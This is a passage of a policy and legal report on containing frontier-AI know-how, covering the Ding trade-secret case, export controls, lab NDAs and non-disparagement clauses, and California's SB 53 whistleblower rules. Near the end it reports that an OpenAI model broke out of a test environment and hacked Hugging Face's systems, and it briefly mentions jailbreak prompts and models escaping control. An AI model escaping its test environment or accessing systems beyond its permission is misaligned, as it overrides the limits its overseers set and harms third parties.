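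Neither offence depends on whether the secret is dangerous. The heavier one applies when a foreign state stands to gain, while the theft charge covers private buyers, including rival American labs. A plan to give a training method to a friendly government could therefore carry a longer sentence than a plan to sell it to a reckless private company.

### The verdict and the sentence

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts in January 2026 after an eleven-day trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quoted an FBI official who called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Prosecutors sought to show that Ding meant to help the Chinese state by citing presentations in which he referred to national AI policy, his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and evidence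 that he intended to help two state-controlled bodies with a supercomputer and custom chips. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that one of his lawyers told the jury, referring to the files, "He never used them, he never transferred them."

Ding had earlier tried to have the espionage charges dismissed, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, holding that the statute does not require a foreign government to be involved, according to Courthouse News. The statute does require proof of what the defendant intended or knew, and on August 20, 2026, Chhabria ruled that the prosecution had not provided it. He acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)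 reported.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. At most, he had formed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. The counts covered copying between June 2022 and April 2023, months before then.

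Chhabria also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the gap in the prosecution's case to the difference between a company in China and the Chinese government. That difference is decisive in criminal law but matters much less for proliferation, because a private company can train a dangerous model without help from the state, then sell or publish it.

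Xu Yanjun's case had the state connection that Ding's lacked. Xu was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who tried to obtain aircraft-engine secrets from a GE Aviation employee. Belgium arrested him in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. Prosecutors could show whom the theft would benefit because Xu worked for the Chinese government. Evidence this clear will seldom exist when a researcher leaves a frontier lab to found a startup.

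Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported Ding's sentence on September 1: a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Others convicted of trade secret theft have received far longer sentences. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, who pleaded guilty to one count after transferring more than 3,600 files from a company that developed missile-detection sensors. Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, received more than seven years in February 2026. Trade secret theft does not require the stolen information to be dangerous, but a judge can consider the danger when sentencing.

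Ding's sentence will probably do little to deter a senior researcher with an offer worth many millions of dollars, and someone who leaves the country before being arrested may serve no sentence at all. The investigation did more than the sentence to contain the files, because agents seized his devices and the contents of his cloud accounts. It remains unclear whether anyone in China saw the files before then. Ding will still have what he remembers when he leaves prison, but Google's data-centre designs from 2022 and 2023 lose value every year.

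### Sanctions on the companies that stood to gain

The US government can also penalise the company that receives the secrets, even when no American court can reach it. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreign people and companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. According to Foley & Lardner, the government first used the act on February 24, 2026, against the Russian broker that had bought Williams's hacking tools.

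On October 19, 2026, the State Department applied the act to Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus investment entities. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions did not require a finding that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, a claim Chhabria had rejected two months earlier. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. Ding is appealing too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

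Such sanctions probably matter more to MiraclePlus than to Zhisuan. As an incubator, MiraclePlus backs many companies and may want foreign money, so it now has a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. Sanctions would have little effect on a Chinese lab with enough domestic funding. These sanctions also came almost three years after Google discovered the copying, too late to keep the files from anyone.

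### Deemed exports

Export controls can apply while a researcher still works at the lab, whereas prosecution and sanctions follow a theft. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company needs a licence to send listed technology to certain countries. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing such technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee.

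An engineer who explains a controlled process to a colleague at the next desk has released it, and has exported it if the colleague is a foreign person. The rule therefore covers spoken know-how as well as files, even if the engineer has not breached a contract or planned to leave. But it applies only to controlled technology, and much of what a frontier lab keeps secret about training has never been on the control lists. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply.

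Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that a lab can still come under the rule because a model's answer may itself contain controlled technical information. Staff who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology or hacking are the most likely to see such answers, because their job is to elicit them. If the tester is a foreign person, the test may be an unlicensed export, so the rule especially burdens safety work.

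When an employee needs a licence, the employer applies for that person individually, attaches a résumé, and must keep them away from the controlled work until the government decides. Licence exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Separate rules govern weapons-related data, and under them the government's policy is to refuse all licences for Chinese nationals.

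Companies in defence and chipmaking have handled this for decades with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see which technology. Just Security's article recommends that AI labs adopt similar plans but log different things. A defence firm can log who opens a stored file, but an AI model can produce controlled information on request, so a lab would have to log staff prompts and the model's responses. Most foreign staff never need controlled information, so under such a plan they could work normally, and the lab could concentrate its vetting on the few who do.

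The plan can limit what foreign staff learn but not what they do with it later. Someone who learns a controlled method under licence and then goes home still needs permission to pass it on there, but the US government would find it very hard to discover that they had passed it on without permission.

### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as its more restricted Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access either model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the letter as covering even "foreign national Anthropic employees". The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a named company without first putting the product on a public list. Mayer Brown's *Commerce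 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to AI models, and to access to them, unprecedented.

The stated worry was misuse by military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters account of the letter relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). RUSI also mentions a dispute over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Neither reason concerned an employee suspected of leaking or departing staff taking knowledge with them.

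Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone late the same day (Kahn, 2026). Its foreign employees lost access to the company's best models. On June 26 a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing such models.

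The order was a poor way to contain know-how. The foreign researchers who had helped build Mythos 5 remembered how they had done it, and the order did not stop them from resigning. It kept them from using the model, which may have slowed their work considerably, since frontier labs increasingly do research with their own models. It also treated a British safety researcher and a Chinese intelligence officer as the same kind of risk.

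The order's legal basis is also unsettled. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that nobody has decided whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. The reply is text, and the weights stay on the company's computers. A court might have decided this if Anthropic had sued, but the controls ended after eighteen days. The Commerce Department could send a similar letter to any lab about its next model.

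### How much of the workforce is foreign

Just Security's article cites an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, in July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker showing that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions.

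These figures overstate how many people an order like the one in June would exclude. Many foreign-born researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, and an American who studied in Europe counts as foreign-educated. Conference authors are also an imperfect guide to lab staff because the labs are publishing less, and the labs do not release their own numbers. Even so, a lab that had to exclude foreign persons would probably lose a large part of its research staff.

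Before June, administration officials floated barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of that month's executive order on AI. The case for such a ban is that Chinese law can compel citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services, relatives in China can come under pressure, and a lab cannot easily tell which employee has received such a demand. A rule based on citizenship is also quick to apply and does not require judging anyone's character.

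Just Security's article opposes the ban on the ground that exclusion pushes talent towards rivals. China, the main alternative destination, recruits through state programmes such as Qiming, including foreigners with no ties to the country. Xi Jinping has set a goal of gaining an advantage in the competition for talent by 2035. If excluded researchers go to China, they take with them the know-how that the ban was meant to keep out of the country.

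Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The US government kept him from leaving for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions reported in 2024 that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018. The initiative was meant to counter economic espionage, but the department also prosecuted academics under it. About two thirds of the scientists who left went to China. Most of those who left were academics who may have feared prosecution, and other things also drew scientists to China in those years, so the figure is only a rough guide to how AI engineers would respond to losing access to a model.

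The argument is weaker where the restriction is narrow. A Chinese researcher barred only from running weapons-related tests has much less reason to leave than one who cannot open the company's main model. Ding's case also gives little support to a test based on citizenship. The evidence against him consisted of undisclosed jobs, travel and copied files, which a lab could look for in any employee. Williams, who sold to the Russian broker, is an Australian who had worked for one of his country's intelligence agencies.

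### Limits on leaving

China also worries about losing AI know-how. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared they might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the American government might detain them as a bargaining chip. The following month The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research staff. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and China has published no such rule, so it is hard to say how many people the limits affect.

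Holding a researcher's passport prevents a move abroad when an injunction fails to, because it takes effect before the person leaves the country. It also stops researchers from attending conferences and visiting colleagues abroad, and gives those already overseas a reason to stay there.

The US government has mostly tried to control what its citizens do abroad, without stopping them from going. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred citizens and permanent residents from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, wherever they lived and whatever their contracts allowed. The Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rule meant. The rule worked like a noncompete imposed by the government, with criminal penalties. No rule this broad covers AI training.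 A narrower rule against supporting military intelligence in countries such as China could apply to an American who knowingly helped train a model for that purpose.

The US government can also revoke a passport. In Haig v. Agee (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the revocation of Philip Agee's passport because his activities were likely to cause serious damage to national security. Agee, a former CIA officer, was exposing the agency's personnel from abroad. The government would find it far harder to justify revoking the passport of an engineer who had accepted a job at a foreign AI lab but had disclosed nothing.

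## Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Labs in California cannot delay a researcher's next job, but they can ask researchers to sign confidentiality agreements, or NDAs. By one survey's estimate, 88% of US firms use NDAs, which cover about 57% of workers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had staff promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped most of those promises in 2024. In November 2026, Google removed them from new contracts but left old contracts unchanged.

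### What an NDA adds to trade secret law

*Beyond Trade Secrecy* (Hrdy and Seaman, 2024) explains why employers use NDAs when state and federal law already protect trade secrets. A signed NDA tells employees what to keep confidential and serves as evidence in a trade secret suit. It also gives the employer a second claim, because a judge who finds that the information was not a trade secret may still hold the employee liable for breach of contract.

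A contract claim is also easier to prove than a trade secret claim. In a trade secret case, the employer must first show that the information qualifies as a trade secret. Under an NDA, the employer has to show that the employee signed the agreement, that the information fits its definition, and that the employee disclosed or used the information. The employer usually writes the definition, so it can include information that trade secret law might not protect.

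Trade secret law protects information only if its secrecy has economic value, so it may not cover some dangerous information. Suppose a tester finds prompts that make an unreleased model explain how to produce a nerve agent. The prompts would be very useful to a terrorist, but a competitor would pay little for them, so a court might doubt that they are a trade secret. An NDA can cover them regardless of their market value.

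Most NDAs forbid disclosing the information and also using it, even unintentionally. On paper, an NDA therefore covers training settings that a researcher only remembers. The old employer would still struggle to discover such a use, as xAI did when it sued OpenAI. An NDA binds only the people who signed it. xAI could not sue OpenAI for breaking Xuechen Li's agreement, because OpenAI had made no promise to xAI. The old employer can sometimes sue the new one for interfering with a contract, but trade secret law applies to the new employer directly and allows larger damages.

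NDAs last much longer than noncompetes. The ones Hrdy and Seaman studied almost never had a time limit, and courts in many states do not require one. A security clearance brings a similar lifelong duty. An indefinite duty suits secrets that spread slowly enough to outlast a year of garden leave. Hrdy and Seaman would end the duty when the information stops being secret, which would weaken containment very little because an employee's silence cannot contain a training method that has already been published.

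### When an NDA works like a noncompete

Hrdy and Seaman collected 446 confidentiality agreements that came to light in federal trade secret suits between May 2016 and May 2017. About 40% did not expressly exclude information that was public or generally known in the industry, according to their ProMarket article *Confidentiality Agreements Can Act Like Noncompetes* (2024). One agreement let the company decide in its "sole judgment" what was confidential. Because the sample comes from disputes that reached court, it may overrepresent aggressive employers. It also predates the frontier labs' competition for staff.

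A confidentiality agreement can be broad enough to keep someone out of their profession. In Brown v. TGS Management (2020), a securities trader had promised to keep all information "used or usable in" trading securities confidential indefinitely. The California Court of Appeal held that this amounted to a noncompete, which state law voids. In January 2022, a San Francisco trial court refused to enforce Google's NDA because it did not make clear that employees could use the skills they had learned at Google or describe them to other employers.

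Courts elsewhere have been more willing to enforce NDAs. Hrdy and Seaman describe a 1975 case, Structural Dynamics v. Engineering Mechanics, in which a federal court in Michigan found that former employees had taken no trade secrets, only skill and knowledge. The court held that their noncompetes were unenforceable, but it enforced their NDAs with an injunction and a royalty lasting three years, the time it estimated they would have needed to develop the information independently.

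Many courts now distinguish trade secrets, other confidential information, and an employee's general knowledge and skill. They let an NDA cover the first two but treat one that covers general skill as a noncompete. The distinction can be hard to apply. In Orthofix v. Hunter (2015), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati endorsed it but still enforced an agreement with no exception for general knowledge against a medical device salesman. The trial judge had found that he took only skills and information. English courts draw a similar line. In Faccenda Chicken v Fowler (1986), the Court of Appeal let a former sales manager use what he remembered about customers, prices and delivery routes to start a rival business.

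Hrdy and Seaman want courts to presume that an NDA is unenforceable wherever it goes beyond trade secrets, unless the employer proves that it protects real secrets and does not work like a noncompete. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, argues that narrower NDAs would not endanger a firm's most valuable information, because other law already protects it. This argument is convincing for a training recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars but less so for the nerve agent prompts, whose danger has little to do with their commercial value. Courts could let an NDA cover specified dangerous information even if it has no commercial value.

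A California court would probably void a confidentiality clause that covers everything a lab's researchers learned about training large models. The lab could then be left with only trade secret law to contain its know-how. A clause that names particular methods, datasets and test results is more likely to be enforceable.

### OpenAI's exit papers

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed on the news site Vox that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also barred them from telling anyone it existed. Days earlier, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable future systems, had resigned.

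The agreement was hard to refuse because of how OpenAI paid its staff. Part of their pay came as units that vested over time and entitled them to a share of future profits. Employees would normally expect to keep vested units, as they would keep wages already earned. But OpenAI's papers said that departing employees would lose them unless they signed a release, which included the ban on criticism, within 60 days of leaving. OpenAI also ran the occasional sales at which holders could turn units into cash, and it could exclude people from them. Documents that Vox published the following week showed the company pressing a departing employee to sign within seven days.

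Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting AI progress, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on May 18 that the company had never taken back anyone's vested units and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published the founding documents of the company that held the units. Altman had signed them in April 2023, and they gave OpenAI similar powers. On May 23 OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise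 them. Former employees still had to keep the company's secrets.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, and accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets. The next month, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and promised not to enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

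### The ban on criticism at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London in May 2023 and worked on running electricity grids more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli state. In April 2026 Google also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori resigned on October 20, published an open letter and gave interviews, although her contract banned her from criticising Google for life. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over current military work rather than fears of a future AI catastrophe.

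Colleagues then checked their own contracts and found the same clause. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), The Washington Post reported their protest on November 3 after reading one contract and interviewing two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Many had signed the clause as a condition of being hired. Nobody outside Google knows how many people it covers.

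A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause from new contracts, but staff wanted it removed from existing contracts too. One of them told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* also quotes this remark. By December DeepMind was considering whether to amend the old contracts, according to Steinhorn.

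Google may have left the old contracts unchanged out of inertia, since changing them would require many people to sign an amendment. But the amendment would be short, and if Google never intends to use a clause, it would lose nothing by deleting it.

In the meantime, the executive's assurance may have some legal force. Since the High Trees case of 1947, English courts have been able to hold a party to a clear promise not to enforce its contractual rights, if the other side relied on that promise. But the party can sometimes withdraw the promise by giving reasonable notice, and a court would look closely at what the executive said. The assurance also does not protect current Google employees.

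### Secrets and criticism

A ban on criticism and a duty of secrecy forbid different things, although several reports called DeepMind's clause an NDA. The table compares the two using statements a former researcher might make, with the duty of secrecy assumed to cover only training secrets and dangerous technical details.

| What the former researcher says | Narrow duty of secrecy | Ban on criticism | Help to someone building a dangerous model |
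|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the old lab's cheap new training method and explains how it works | Forbids | Allows | Large |
| Objects to a military contract that newspapers have reported | Allows | Forbids | None |
| Says that managers cut safety tests short before a release | Allows | Forbids | Little or none |
| Says that the lab guards its model weights badly, without details | Allows | Forbids | Little |
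| Publishes prompts that defeat a model's safeguards | Forbids | Forbids if it makes the lab look bad | Large |

A researcher can explain a secret method without breaking a non-disparagement clause, as long as the explanation doesn't criticize the company. Where the clause does forbid disclosing something dangerous, as with the prompts, a narrow NDA forbids it too. Beyond what the NDA covers, the clause keeps staff from criticizing contracts, management and safety, which mostly protects the company's reputation.

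A ban on criticism can even make a lab less secure. Leopold Aschenbrenner has said that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 partly over a memo warning its board that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Whichever account is right, outsiders can press a lab to guard its weights better only if they learn that its security is weak, and former staff are among the few who would know.

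A company could defend a non-disparagement clause by saying that critics tend to support their claims with internal details, and that forbidding all criticism is simpler than arguing over each sentence. Employers similarly justify noncompetes as blunt rules that are easy to police. But a noncompete usually ends within a year or so, while DeepMind's clause lasts for life, and the NDA already forbids disclosing the details that would do harm. Liguori's public statements show that criticism need not involve many such details. Her objections rested largely on contracts that the press had reported. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she also said that Google had received internal and outside warnings about Project Nimbus. That is closer to confidential material, but it would not help anyone train a model.

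A non-disparagement clause makes more sense in the settlement of a dispute, when the promise is mutual and the employee receives money the company did not already owe. OpenAI kept its mutual clauses when it dropped its other non-disparagement clauses. Even in a settlement, a lab could exclude safety concerns from the promise, since the public has an interest in them that neither side can fairly sign away.

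Even without a ban on criticism, a broad NDA can stop staff from speaking about safety problems. An agreement that covers all non-public information also covers unpublished safety test results, so a researcher who says that managers cut the tests short may breach it. OpenAI's former staff are still bound by their confidentiality agreements, and what they can safely say depends on how those agreements define confidential information. Whistleblower statutes override such clauses for some reports. British law protects certain public-interest disclosures, including those by former staff, but Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) points out that it does not cover all public criticism.

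### How an unenforceable clause still silences people

Google would have a difficult case if it sued a former employee for criticising it. To win more than token damages it would have to prove a loss, and one engineer's remarks probably would not measurably harm a company worth about $3.5 trillion. The Human Rights Act 1998 also makes English judges reluctant to restrain speech before a trial. Suing would also bring the criticism far more attention than the former employee could.

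Former employees who want to speak still face a legal risk. Truth is a defence to libel but not to breach of contract, so even accurate criticism could break the promise. They also cannot be sure what a court will decide, and might have to pay Google's legal costs. Liguori told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different".

Hrdy and Seaman cite psychological research suggesting that people obey unenforceable terms because they wrongly believe the terms bind them. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues found a similar effect for void noncompetes, but only after the old employer sent a reminder. Liguori's colleagues at DeepMind looked for the clause after she broke it, so some had probably forgotten it or never noticed it. If so, the clause had not been restraining them, and the publicity may have made some of them more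 cautious before Google's assurance reached them.

OpenAI's clause was much stronger than DeepMind's because OpenAI did not need to sue to enforce it. The company controlled the equity units, so a former employee who refused to sign would have had to go to court to recover them. Even a term that a judge would have thrown out could therefore work. No similar hold over former employees has been reported at DeepMind, which may be one reason Google could give up enforcing its clause so easily.

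Other people who left DeepMind in 2026 also criticised it or the industry in public. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner attacked the company's deal with the Pentagon. Kanchwala reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned in September and warned about the pace and risks of AI development. It is unclear whether any of the three had signed the lifelong clause. Their statements show that not everyone who leaves DeepMind stays silent, but nobody can count those who decided to keep quiet, because they leave no public trace.

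OpenAI's reversal shows more clearly what such a clause suppresses, because it freed people who had already signed one. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left more than a year earlier, then wrote that he had signed his only to avoid losing his vested equity. In June he signed the open letter under his own name. Two other former OpenAI employees signed the letter anonymously, even though the company had lifted most of its bans on criticism about two weeks earlier.

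## California's SB 53 and other whistleblower protection

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, objected to the limits of ordinary whistleblower law as well as to the bans on criticism at OpenAI and elsewhere. That law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers the paper raised were not illegal. An employee who believed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon might have no violation to report.

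Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind, according to TIME. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. In the letter, the signatories asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and accepted that staff should use it before going public. They also wanted companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. A lab would find this hard to promise, because the employee would usually decide whether the other routes had failed.

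The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is the first American law written for AI lab employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of it requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and a shorter part protects whistleblowers.

### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules bind frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rules protect a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This should include people who test models for dangerous abilities or guard the weights. It probably leaves out most researchers who design training runs, even though they may be the first to see that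 something has gone wrong. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

SB 53's definition of who is protected mentions only employees, so it excludes contractors, such as an outside specialist hired to attack a lab's model for a month. The law is less clear about former staff, whom it does not mention. Someone fired for making a report can presumably sue, since they were an employee when the company retaliated. If a researcher resigns, reports a danger a year later, and the company then shuts them out of a share sale, their claim would be much weaker.

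Staff who are not covered employees under SB 53 are still protected by California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 expressly preserves. That section protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency or a superior. An engineer who works on training is therefore protected when reporting that the lab has misled the public about a catastrophic risk, but not when reporting a danger that involves no suspected breach of the law.

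### Which dangers count, and who may hear of them

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if it results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which rules out most objections to military contracts.

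Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this threshold is too high. They describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her concerns were not a factor, and she disputes the reason it gave. Whatever the reason for her firing, harm to children from a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

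Covered employees can also report any violation of SB 53's duties on developers, however small. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft. A security engineer who finds that the weights are less well protected than the framework describes can report this without estimating how many deaths a theft could cause. Whistleblower law does the most to limit proliferation in cases like this, because the report could lead the lab to fix the weakness before anyone exploits it.

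The report must go to one of four recipients: California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, independent experts or the state's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their own incident reports to that office.

### The internal channel, contracts and remedies

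SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report concerns to the company anonymously. The company must update the person every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any who are accused in a report. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and making companies remind staff of their rights.

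A frontier developer also may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting to the four recipients. It may not enter into a contract that prevents the employee from making reports protected by section 1102.5, such as telling another government agency about a suspected breach of the law. Neither ban covers statements to the press or the public. A lifelong promise never to criticise the company in public, like those at OpenAI and DeepMind, would therefore be lawful under SB 53 as long as it still allowed these protected reports.

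An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This matters in cases like that of the OpenAI executive, where the employer gives an unrelated reason and an outsider cannot tell which reason is the real one. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, but must consider whether retaliation would frighten other staff. The order stays in force during an appeal. The judge can also award lawyers' fees. The whistleblower part of SB 53 offers no reward for reporting and sets no amount of damages.

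### Whether anyone has used it

No lawsuit under these provisions seems to have become public by early December 2026. An inside report would have been useful in the case behind the state's largest AI investigation. During a cybersecurity test in summer 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

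SB 53 requires companies to report incidents that have happened, most categories of which require actual harm, but it can protect employees who report a risk. A tester who had warned the Attorney General that the test environment was insecure could have been protected if it was reasonable to fear a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage, even though the real attack caused much less.

Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating after the hack and sued OpenAI in November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleged that the company had withheld the full list of incidents it knew about and had answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). An employee could have told investigators what to ask for. One may have done so without the public knowing,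 because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports his office has reviewed, which should give the first public evidence of how often staff use the law.

### Immunity for reporting a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers the trade secrets that a whistleblower's report may contain, which SB 53 does not deal with directly. Under the Act's immunity provision, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in a court filing made under seal. It protects contractors as well as employees, and employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that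 leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues the worker who signed the agreement.

The immunity does not excuse unlawful access to files, and a court might not accept it at the start of a case. In Unum v. Loftus (2016), an insurance manager who had carried documents out of the office said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. A federal judge in Massachusetts ordered him to return the documents and let the company's suit go ahead, because it was not yet clear what they contained or what he meant to do with them. The provision also mentions only trade secret law, so an employer might still try to sue for breach of an NDA, although American courts often refuse to enforce contracts that would stop someone reporting a crime to the authorities.

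Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, covers contracts more directly. It forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce an NDA. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for threatening staff with discipline in a confidentiality statement, although the SEC knew of no case in which KBR had used the statement to stop anyone. On that reasoning, Google's assurance that it would not enforce its old clauses would not excuse a clause that the rule forbids.

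The rule helps an AI researcher only when the danger also matters to investors. A company that tells investors its model is safe while hiding a test that shows otherwise may have misled them. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI employees can sometimes claim protection on this basis. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made staff seek the company's permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make such reports. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action.

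### British and European law

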